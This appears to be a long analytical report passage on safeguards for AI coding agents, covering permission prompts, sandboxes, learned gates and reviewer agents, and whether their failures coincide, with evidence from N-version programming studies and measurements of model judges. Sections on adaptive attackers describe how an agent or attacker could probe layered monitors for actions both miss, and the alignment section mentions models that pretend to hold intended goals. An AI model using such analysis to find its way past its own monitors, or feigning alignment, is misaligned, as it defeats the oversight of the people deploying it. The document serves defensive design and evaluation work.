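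Most requests are harmless, and a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts that rate with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another, so the contrast is weak evidence about safety.

Anthropic's controlled study is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would, and those who got through 50 requests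 may have been quicker to approve them from the start. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But even if real developers refused several times as often, they would still miss a large share of dangerous commands.

Experienced users let agents run without approval more often, but they also interrupt them more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from an Anthropic study of its users. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. To do so, they have to notice the problem, which the company expects to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

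Many users turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Permission checks that interrupt users too often can therefore provide little restriction or protection.

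A sandbox lets an agent ask for permission less often without removing the protection. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Anthropic saw 84% fewer permission requests in internal use after adding a sandbox to Claude Code. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies started from different baselines, and fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean more finished work, but both results suggest that containment doesn't only take capability away.

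Codex combines a boundary with a gate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that replaces the user in reviewing requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review, and the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the rest. When too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

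Learned gates can also reduce interruptions without changing the boundary, which supports the capability argument. Anthropic says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although early adopters may differ from other teams in other ways. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

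### Three boundaries in one company's products

Anthropic contains its three main agent products in different ways, so they offer a rough test of both sides' claims.

| Product and boundary | What the agent can reach | What it cannot do | What isolation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai: a temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files within the session, and outside services the user connects | Open files on the user's computer, or keep a workspace between sessions | Time to start the container; a low ceiling on useful work |
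| Claude Code: a local sandbox with approvals | Files on the user's computer for reading; the project folder for writing | Write elsewhere or use the network without permission | Little delay, but repeated configuration and a user who understands shell commands |
| Claude Cowork: a local virtual machine | A folder the user selects, Claude's settings folder, and connected services | See the rest of the computer or the keys in its keychain | Time to start a whole virtual machine; less visibility for security software |

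The claude.ai container is the best example of containment taking capability away. Anthropic acknowledges that the container keeps both the possible damage and the agent's usefulness low. The agent can't repair a project on a user's own computer, for instance. But the container also lets Anthropic run code for large numbers of strangers on its own servers without asking anyone to approve each command.

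Claude Code's sandbox takes away less capability, partly because it allows exceptions. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so the user can allow an exception when the agent needs one. This keeps the agent useful, but the exception is only as safe as the judgement of a user who may be tired. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

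Cowork is meant for office workers, most of whom can't judge a shell command, so asking them to approve one would achieve little. Anthropic gave them a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. Without it, the company would probably have had to offer these users a much weaker agent or rely on meaningless approvals. This is the clearest of the three cases in which containment lets an agent do more.

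At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the part that runs the model outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the small programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, because some of them need to reach local databases. Within the shared folder, users can limit the agent to reading, allow it to read and write, or allow it to write but not delete. The no-delete setting prevents one kind of damage and leaves most of the work possible, so a well-chosen boundary need not take away much capability.

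Isolation also kept out the customers' own security tools. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork appears as a single program to this software, which can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Containment therefore takes away a chance for defenders at any company to notice an attack in progress, and a company whose compliance rules require it to monitor every computer may have to refuse the product.

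### What restrictions cost in finished tasks

Counts of permission requests don't show how much work an agent completes inside a boundary. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this for twelve models from six or more developers, each running in a fixed set of agent software. They used the 89 command-line tasks of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ran each task three times under each of three policies:

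- Under the open policy, the agent had administrator rights, an unrestricted network and permission to write anywhere.
- Under the middle policy, it lost its administrator rights and kept the rest.
- Under the strict policy, it could also reach only a fixed list of about 205 internet domains and write only in a small work area, and the researchers closed off the remaining ways to gain extra privileges.

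Under the strict policy, the models' task success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their running costs rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest increase in cost.

The policy made seven tasks impossible by forbidding something each one required. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the network allowlist, the read-only files and the remaining restrictions together lowered it by less than two further points. That is encouraging for egress control, although an allowlist of 205 domains leaves many destinations open.

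Nearly all the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked under the strict policy. Success on those tasks dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success on the other 50 went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A company can often find out beforehand which of its tasks a boundary will disrupt by running known solutions inside it. False alarms from a learned gate are harder to predict.

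The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them, but more of them ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. On two tasks that the researchers examined closely, the typical cost of a run roughly tripled. This was almost always because the agent built a replacement for whatever the policy had blocked, for instance by compiling its tools from source code. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. Telling them might have saved some of this effort, but the researchers didn't test this.

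The performance loss in an ordinary company could be larger or smaller than these numbers. Terminal-Bench normally lets agents change their containers freely, so its tasks may depend on administrator rights more often than everyday programming does. But the strict policy left files readable, including any credentials, and a policy that hid them might reduce performance more. The average loss of about seven points matches CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo, though the tasks are too different to rank the two defences. The study didn't measure how well any of the policies stops an attack.

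A larger limitation is that the agents ran unattended under all three policies. The study therefore measured the capability agents lose under containment, but not what they gain if containment allows them to work without approvals. The 72.5% result isn't achievable for a company that would never let an unsandboxed agent run without approvals. Such a company has to compare a sandboxed agent working alone with an unsandboxed one that keeps stopping to ask for approval, and no independent study has yet made that comparison.

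### The version of the claim that survives

The contrast doesn't hold in general, because gates also block useful work and boundaries also let agents work with less supervision. A narrower version does hold. Containment often has little downside when it removes access that a task doesn't need, but removing access that the task does need makes the task impossible, as happened with the seven blocked tasks. For the access that the task needs, the owner has to rely on prevention to make p low enough.

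The coding agent needs a cloud service to test its project, but it doesn't need the keys to the live database. A separate test account would let it do the whole job and remove most of the possible damage. If the developer asks it to repair the live database, however, any boundary that stopped it from changing that database would also stop the repair. A recent backup would make many mistakes reversible and so lower D, but some damage would remain possible.

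NVIDIA recommends a scheme that roughly follows this division. The agent can work freely in its project folder, except on configuration files, and can carry out a few listed operations outside it. Anything else needs a person's approval each time, and no approval can override the company's ban on touching critical files. Because approval requests are rare, people are more likely to read them.

Before letting the agent repair the live database alone, the owner has to check whether L / p covers the damage that remains. If that damage would ruin the company, or if p is little more than a guess, the formula can't justify letting the agent work alone. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

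## When may the failure rates of two layers be multiplied?

The failure rates of two layers may be multiplied only if their errors are independent, meaning that one layer's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. Companies that put two checks on an agent's actions usually justify the pair by multiplying their failure rates. In a typical case given by Yang, a set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a model judge misses 10.5%, so the two together should miss about 1.4% if their errors are independent.

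Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams each write their own version. Much of the theory of shared failures comes from that work.

### From a product to a conditional rate

Suppose that 10,000 harmful commands reach the coding agent's gate and the gate misses 10% of them. The sandbox then faces 1,000 commands. If it misses 10% of those, 100 commands do damage, or 1% of the original 10,000. With p₁ for the gate's miss rate and p₂ for the sandbox's, the product rule is

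joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂

The second step assumed that the sandbox does as well against the 1,000 commands that beat the gate as it does against harmful commands in general. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

joint miss rate = p₁ × (the sandbox's miss rate on commands that the gate has missed)

This form always holds, because it simply counts the failures in two steps. In a longer stack, each further layer multiplies the result by its miss rate on the cases that got past all the layers before it.

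The average miss rate of a containment layer is therefore the wrong number to use when a gate filters commands first. The gate removes the harmful commands it detects, so a sandbox test on all harmful commands consists mostly of commands that would never reach the sandbox.

How much this matters depends on why the gate fails. If a command gets past a pattern filter only because of its wording, the sandbox is no less effective against it. But if the gate allows a transfer because it goes to a destination the agent uses every day, the sandbox will allow it too, since the destination is on its allowlist. Both layers then depend on the same assumption about what is normal.

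If nobody knows how far the two sets of misses overlap, the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 10% could be anywhere from zero to 10%. A correlation coefficient, φ, locates a pair within that range. It is 0 when the errors are independent, and it reaches 1 only when the two layers miss exactly the same cases. The joint miss rate is then

p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 to the 0.01 from the product rule, so the joint miss rate is 4.6%. The sandbox misses 46% of the commands that reach it, although it missed 10% in its own test. Of the 10,000 harmful commands, 460 do damage, compared with 100 under independence. A correlation of 0.4 is plausible, since Yang found a median of 0.43 between pairs of model judges.

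For a given positive correlation between the layers' misses, the product rule's relative error grows as the layers improve. If each layer misses 1%, the joint miss rate is 0.01% when the misses are independent, but 0.41%, about forty times as much, when their correlation is 0.4.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Two layers don't necessarily fail independently just because different companies build them and they share no code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, while studying N-version programming at NASA's Langley Research Center. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used.

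Eckhardt and Lee imagined the whole population of programmers who might take on such a job. For each possible input x, they let θ(x) be the share of that population whose programs would fail on it. If a project picks two programmers at random, and they work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this gives

joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

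The squared average is the joint failure rate that the product rule predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. When it is above zero, separately built programs fail together more often, on average, than the product rule predicts. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

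The effect can be very large. Suppose 90% of harmful commands are easy to stop and 10% are hard, and the same commands are hard for both the coding agent's gate and its sandbox to stop.

| Kind of command | Share of all commands | Gate misses | Sandbox misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |

Within each group the two layers are independent, so the joint miss rate for hard commands is 0.91 × 0.91. The layers are dependent only when the groups are combined, because a command that the gate misses is more likely to be hard. Hard commands make up 10% of all commands but 91% of those the gate misses. The sandbox therefore misses 83% of the commands that reach it, so adding it lowers the overall miss rate only from 10% to 8.3%.

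Eckhardt and Lee also give a much milder example. Two coins each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the condition is chosen at random before each joint toss. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so the product rule gives 25% for both coming up tails, while the true rate is 26%. The rule is nearly right because the two conditions differ so little. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between cases, not on how often a layer fails, so rare misses concentrated in a few kinds of case violate independence more than frequent misses spread evenly.

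The two researchers had no measurements of θ, so they tried distributions they considered reasonable. In one of these, nearly 99% of inputs make no program fail, and the worst inputs make a tenth of the programs fail. A single program fails twice in 10,000 runs on average. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions are enough to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, but under this distribution the system needs seventeen.

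The result describes an average over all the pairs of programs a project might have produced. A particular pair can do better or worse, and may even have no failures in common. So the theorem doesn't give the joint miss rate of any company's gate and sandbox, but it does show that developing two layers separately is no reason to assume they fail independently.

How likely identical machines are to fail depends on the conditions they run under. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump has failed to start, the conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, conditions that disable one pump always disable the other, so the second pump adds no protection.

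### An experiment with 27 programs

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier project had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them.

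They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results for that input differed from the reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs if failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance. Three or more programs failed on 704 of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

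Shared teaching at one university doesn't explain this, because the common faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Some of these faults were simple misconceptions. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

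Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs, however. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, faults that looked unrelated, in quite different parts of the programs, sometimes caused failures on the same inputs. Reviewers who look for identical flaws in two layers can therefore miss much of the overlap between the layers' failures.

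Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and some of his former students objected that the study's programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published studies that reported failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had ever tested for independence. A later NASA experiment tested for independence using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

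The experiment used one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. A single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, while a system of three programs that took the majority answer failed about 40 times, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. The product rule, applied to the individual failure rates, would have predicted about one failure per million for the three-program system.

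An agent's gate and sandbox can each stop a harmful command alone, so an extra layer that can only block can't override the others. When programs vote instead, adding more of them can make the result worse on inputs that most of the programs get wrong, because the wrong answers then tend to win. An extra blocking layer avoids this problem but may still add very little protection.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. To support a joint failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure. Developers of agent security are not yet aiming for a rate that low. If 1% of harmful commands get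 past both layers, a test on 1,000 such commands should turn up about ten joint misses, which is enough to tell 1% from 8.3%.

### Designing layers to fail on different cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers, who find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens when a project deliberately makes its teams use different methods. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the joint failure rate becomes

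p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and zero if difficulty for one is unrelated to difficulty for the other. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case both layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

Suppose instead that the sandbox in the earlier example has a different weakness from the gate. The gate still misses 1% of the easy commands and 91% of the hard ones, but the sandbox misses 11% of the commands that are easy for the gate and only 1% of those that are hard for it. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only 0.19%, compared with 8.3% when the same commands were hard for both and 1% under independence. Because the individual miss rates are the same in all three cases, testing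 each layer alone could not distinguish these designs.

This is the best argument for combining a gate that interprets commands with a sandbox that limits their effects. Difficult wording should cause errors only in the gate. But the things that make a case hard must differ between the two controls, and using different technologies doesn't guarantee that. If both rely on the same administrator's decision about which destinations are normal, an error in that decision will make both fail on the same transfers, even though one is a language model and the other is part of the operating system.

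Littlewood and Miller's result shows what is possible in theory. In practice, a project can require different methods but can't ensure that the covariance is negative, and it usually doesn't know the difficulty pattern of either method. Twelve years later, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviewed the field and found clear evidence that diverse versions improve reliability to some extent, but no agreement on how much. Because independence can't be assumed, someone has to assess the actual dependence in each system, which the paper describes as hard.

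It helps if engineers understand one layer well. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives a cautious upper limit on joint failure for a system with one software channel and one hardware channel, without assuming independence. The limit requires only the software's average failure rate and information about how difficulty varies for the hardware, which engineers are more likely to have. Something similar could work for agents. Hardly anyone can say which commands a learned judge will find hard, but the failure conditions of a sandbox may be easier to list. If the sandbox's owner can show that it misses no more than 2% of any kind of command, including the kinds the gate tends to miss, then a gate that misses 10% and this sandbox together miss at most 0.2%.

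Language models have also made it easy to write many versions of the same program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with this. The versions may be even more likely to fail together if one model writes them all, since they then share an author as well as a specification. The same applies when a company adds a second judge by giving the same model another prompt.

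### Causes that disable several layers at once

Two layers can fail together because some cases are harder for both to stop. They can also do so because something outside the case has disabled both. For example, an intruder with an administrator's stolen password may be able to turn off the gate and rewrite the sandbox's rules, and then even the crudest harmful command gets through.

Reliability engineers often summarise such common-cause failures with the beta factor, the probability that, when one channel of a system has failed, a common cause has disabled the others as well. Littlewood cites values between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware systems, based on scanty data. For two layers with the same small failure rate p, the joint failure rate is roughly β × p, because coincidental joint failures are much rarer. If p is one in 1,000 and β is 0.1, both layers fail about once in 10,000 cases, compared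 with once in a million if their failures were independent.

Littlewood repeats an example from an earlier study, in which a system has three channels, needs at least two of them to work, and must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the channels fail independently, each can fail 18 times in 1,000 demands and the system will still meet that target. With a realistic allowance for common causes of failure, each can fail only about five times.

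The beta factor is convenient because it is a single number, but a constant β implies that joint failures decline in proportion to individual ones. Littlewood doubts that they always do, since the work that removes ordinary faults may leave the common ones untouched. In the earlier example, suppose that engineers cut each layer's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000 without removing the common cause. Both layers still fail together once in 10,000 cases, so β rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A β measured before the improvement would put the joint failure rate at a fifth of its true value. A β taken from pumps or valves is of very little use to the owner of a coding agent in any case.

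In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for causes of failure that alignment techniques share. These techniques are meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, mostly by shaping how developers train and design them, so in agent security they count as prevention. Their starting example has ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together in one case in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. The earlier pattern of easy and hard cases gives a joint failure rate of 3.9% for ten layers, far closer to perfect correlation than to independence.

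Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to the usual way of training models: learning from people's ratings of the model's answers, learning from another model's ratings, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. The same five conditions might defeat all three. In one, a model starts pretending early in its development that it has the intended goals. In another, judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. A developer who stacks these three techniques may therefore gain less protection than three independent layers would give.

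Some other combinations look less likely to fail together. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging answers well. Dung and Mai conclude that these two techniques would together cover almost all of the seven conditions. However, in their own analysis both are vulnerable to one condition, in which a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training. Techniques that depart further from current practice share fewer weaknesses with the cheap ones, but they cost more or produce less capable systems, so companies have less reason to use them.

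Dung and Mai's study is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. The entries in its table are judgements, and some are inconsistent with the text. The table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker models, as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. A correlation also can't be calculated from such a table, because it doesn't show how often each condition occurs or how often a technique fails when it does. The four programs that compared cosines also shared a fault, yet they rarely failed together. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model. They consider such controls promising additions because the controls work so differently from the techniques in the table, but the paper doesn't test this.

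### How an extra layer can make things worse

In the calculations so far, a second layer that can only block has at worst added no protection. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that redundancy can also do harm, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work on accidents treats complexity as a hazard in itself. Sagan's argument has three parts, and each has a counterpart in agent security.

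An added safeguard makes the system more complex and can become a shared cause of failure. At a nuclear site, every extra guard is one more person who might help a thief. Similarly, a program that holds all of an agent's keys protects them from the model, but it also puts them in one place for a conventional attacker to find. The gate and sandbox together miss 4.6% of harmful commands. If installing the sandbox also created a new way in that worked in 6% of cases, the company would be slightly worse off than with the gate alone.

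People may also take less care when they know there is another layer of defence. Frequent requests already tire employees who approve an agent's commands, and they may read the commands even less closely if they know there is a sandbox. The team that maintains the sandbox may postpone a repair because the approval step catches most harmful commands. If so, the miss rates that the company measured before combining the layers no longer apply to either one.

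Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take greater risks. Owners do this deliberately when they widen an agent's access as its failure rate falls, which is dangerous if they calculate that rate with the product rule. An owner who adds a sandbox to a gate that misses 10%, and believes that the pair misses 1%, can justify access that could do ten times as much damage. If the pair actually misses 4.6%, the expected loss is 4.6 times what the owner meant to accept, which was the expected loss with the gate alone and the original access.

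The programming experiments are evidence against the part of Sagan's argument about shared faults. Knight and Leveson's three-program systems failed far less often than single programs, despite their shared faults. In the NASA experiment, the failure rate fell from 0.6% for one program to 0.02% for three. So imperfect independence alone doesn't make redundancy backfire. But the programs ran on test inputs, with nobody around to relax or take bigger risks, so the experiments don't test the rest of his argument.

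The kind of layer added also matters. A second human approver may well check less carefully because of the first, but a sandbox enforces the same rules with or without a gate in front of it. Only the people who maintain the sandbox can become careless, and a company can guard against that by holding each team accountable for its own layer's miss rate, measured with the other layer switched off. Taking more risk isn't necessarily a mistake either. If an owner knows the true joint miss rate and chooses to use the improvement to give the agent further useful access, the second layer has still served its purpose. Sagan's argument implies that the benefit of a second layer depends on what people do after they install it, not that two layers are usually worse than one.

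### An attacker needs only one case

These failure rates are averages over a set of cases. For an agent's own mistakes, the work it does determines how often each case comes up, and a test can try to reproduce those frequencies. An adaptive attacker, however, will choose the cases that both layers miss.

Suppose both layers apply fixed rules and exactly one in a million harmful commands gets past both. The joint miss rate is only 0.0001%, but an attacker who has found that command can keep using it.

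Even if two layers fail independently, some commands can get past both. If each layer misses 1% of a million possible commands and the two sets of misses are unrelated, about 100 commands will get past both. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, only two in a million inputs defeated eight programs at once, so random inputs would seldom hit them. But an opponent who could choose the input would have beaten a voting system built from three of the eight programs that one of those inputs defeated, every time, by submitting that input.

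For this reason Yang, who measured how often agent gates fail together, warns companies facing an adaptive attacker not to rely on even a nearly independent pair of gates for protection against an attack aimed at the actions both miss. Yang tested the gates on fixed sets of actions that nobody had adapted to them.

Even so, a second layer can make an attacker's search longer. If one command in 100 gets past each layer, and the layers are independent, an attacker who guesses blindly needs about 10,000 attempts on average, which may be enough to get the attacker noticed. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt and can solve the two problems separately. Finding a command that gets past the gate then takes about 100 attempts, and adjusting it to get past the sandbox takes about 100 more, for a total of about 200 instead of 10,000. Clear error messages help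 an honest agent find a permitted way to finish its task, but they also help an agent looking for a way around its limits.

Against an adaptive attacker, the owner needs to know whether any harmful action can get past both layers, which an average failure rate can't show. If the coding agent's sandbox blocks all outside connections and works as intended, no command can send the keys to a stranger, even if the gate misses every harmful one. Each destination the owner adds to the allowed list may make such a command possible, and an attacker needs to find only one.

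## Do the errors of real agent safeguards coincide?

Two language models that check an agent's actions tend to miss the same harmful ones, while a language model and a fixed list of rules mostly miss different ones. The main evidence comes from Yang, who reported in October 2026 how one rule list and four model judges classified the same 1,119 proposed actions.

Of these actions, 560 were harmful enough that a gate should block them, 379 were harmless and 180 deserved only a warning. The rule list contained 174 patterns, which software compared with the text of each action. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. No attacker adapted the actions to the gates.

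The actions came from three collections. The first had 300 actions and had been used to tune the rules. The second had 630, written by the team behind the rule list, who added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The third had 189 and covered cloud accounts, databases and software-build systems, which the rules did not target. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

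### Pairs that fail together and pairs that don't

The table gives the results for four pairs of gates on the 560 harmful actions. A referral to a person counts as a catch.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
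| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

The product rule closely predicts how often the rules and a judge both miss a harmful action, but it badly underestimates how often two judges do. Opus missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. It missed seven of the 75 that the rules missed (9%), which is about its usual rate, but 29 of the 59 that Haiku missed (49%), which is nearly five times that rate.

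The correlation φ between two safeguards' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. It is 0.43 for Haiku and Opus, and about −0.02 for the rules and Opus. When Yang counted referrals as misses, the median φ was 0.43 for the six pairs of judges and 0.014 for the four pairings of the rules with a judge. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the pairings with the rules.

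### How many independent layers a pair is worth

A correlation doesn't tell an owner how much protection a second gate adds. For that, Yang proposes a measure called the number of multiplication-equivalent layers. It asks how many independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate that the stack actually has:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Haiku and Opus each have a miss rate of 0.105, so g is also 0.105 and n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25, or about 1.3. The two gates together therefore give little more protection than one. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and n is about 2.1.

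A value of n can only be interpreted against its floor, the value it takes when two layers overlap completely. In that case the better layer catches everything the worse one catches, so their joint miss rate equals the lower of the two separate rates. The floor is exactly 1 when the two rates are equal and higher when they differ, even though the second layer adds nothing in either case. The study also included a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86% of harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges scored 1.91 to 1.97, but the floors for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88, so the high scores do not by themselves show near-independence.

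With referrals counted as misses, any two judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, above floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules with one judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09, above floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65. They jointly missed 19 harmful actions, while the rules with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. If referrals count as catches, the four judges jointly miss 5, fewer than three of the four pairings of the rules with a judge. The advantage of the cheaper combination, the rules with one judge, therefore depends on what happens to a referral.

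Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Anthropic models. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with poor records, so the gap may have other causes. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections, with full records. Its pairs with the other four judges were equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

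Designers who lack such measurements often assume a figure instead. *CivicShield* (2026) proposes seven layers of defence for government chatbots, drawn from fields as different as aviation safety and computational biology. The paper first multiplies the layers' miss rates, then acknowledges that several layers rely on understanding the meaning of the text and may fail together. To account for this, it adds a correlation parameter ρ between 0 and 1. For two layers with equal miss rates, its formula treats the pair as 2 − ρ independent layers. Yang's results correspond to a ρ of about 0.7 for Haiku and Opus, and near zero for the rules paired with a judge. A designer who picks ρ by judging how different two layers look could choose almost any value in that range. The paper argues that the layers should overlap little because they come from different fields. That is a reasonable guess, but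 a layer's field of origin doesn't show which attacks it misses.

### A more accurate gate may add nothing

Companies usually test gates one at a time and report each gate's own miss rate. Yang found that this rate did not predict what a gate contributes to a stack.

An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals counted as misses. When Yang placed the improved list behind three judges, it caught nothing that the old list had let through. Nearly every harmful action that the new rules caught had already been caught by all four judges. An owner looking only at the rule list's own score would have thought the stack had become safer.

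In contrast, the blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions still caught a few that the judges had missed. Yang formed the four possible trios of judges, added one more gate to each, and summed the harmful actions that the new gate caught and the trio had missed. The blocklist added nine, a fourth judge added 22 and the full rule list added 86. The same action can be counted more than once, so the totals are only good for ranking the gates.

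Independence alone doesn't help much either. On the third collection, about cloud services and the like, the original rule list missed 52.9% of harmful actions, compared with about 6% on each of the other two. A second layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the first one misses, even if their errors are unrelated. The miss rate rose without any attacker, because the work moved into an area the rules weren't written to cover. The same might happen when a developer first asks the coding agent to manage a cloud account instead of a folder of code.

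The 6% figures also make the rules look better than they are, because the rules were tuned on one collection and patched against the other. A company that buys a rule list should expect a miss rate on its own work closer to the figure for unfamiliar actions, at least until someone writes rules for that work.

### Who catches a referred action

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person, far more than any other gate. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed eight actions (1.4%) and was easily the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, it missed 55 (9.8%), slightly fewer than Opus, which missed 10.9% under the same rule. Counting referrals as misses also raises the joint miss rate of GPT-5.5 and Opus from 1.1% to 4.8%.

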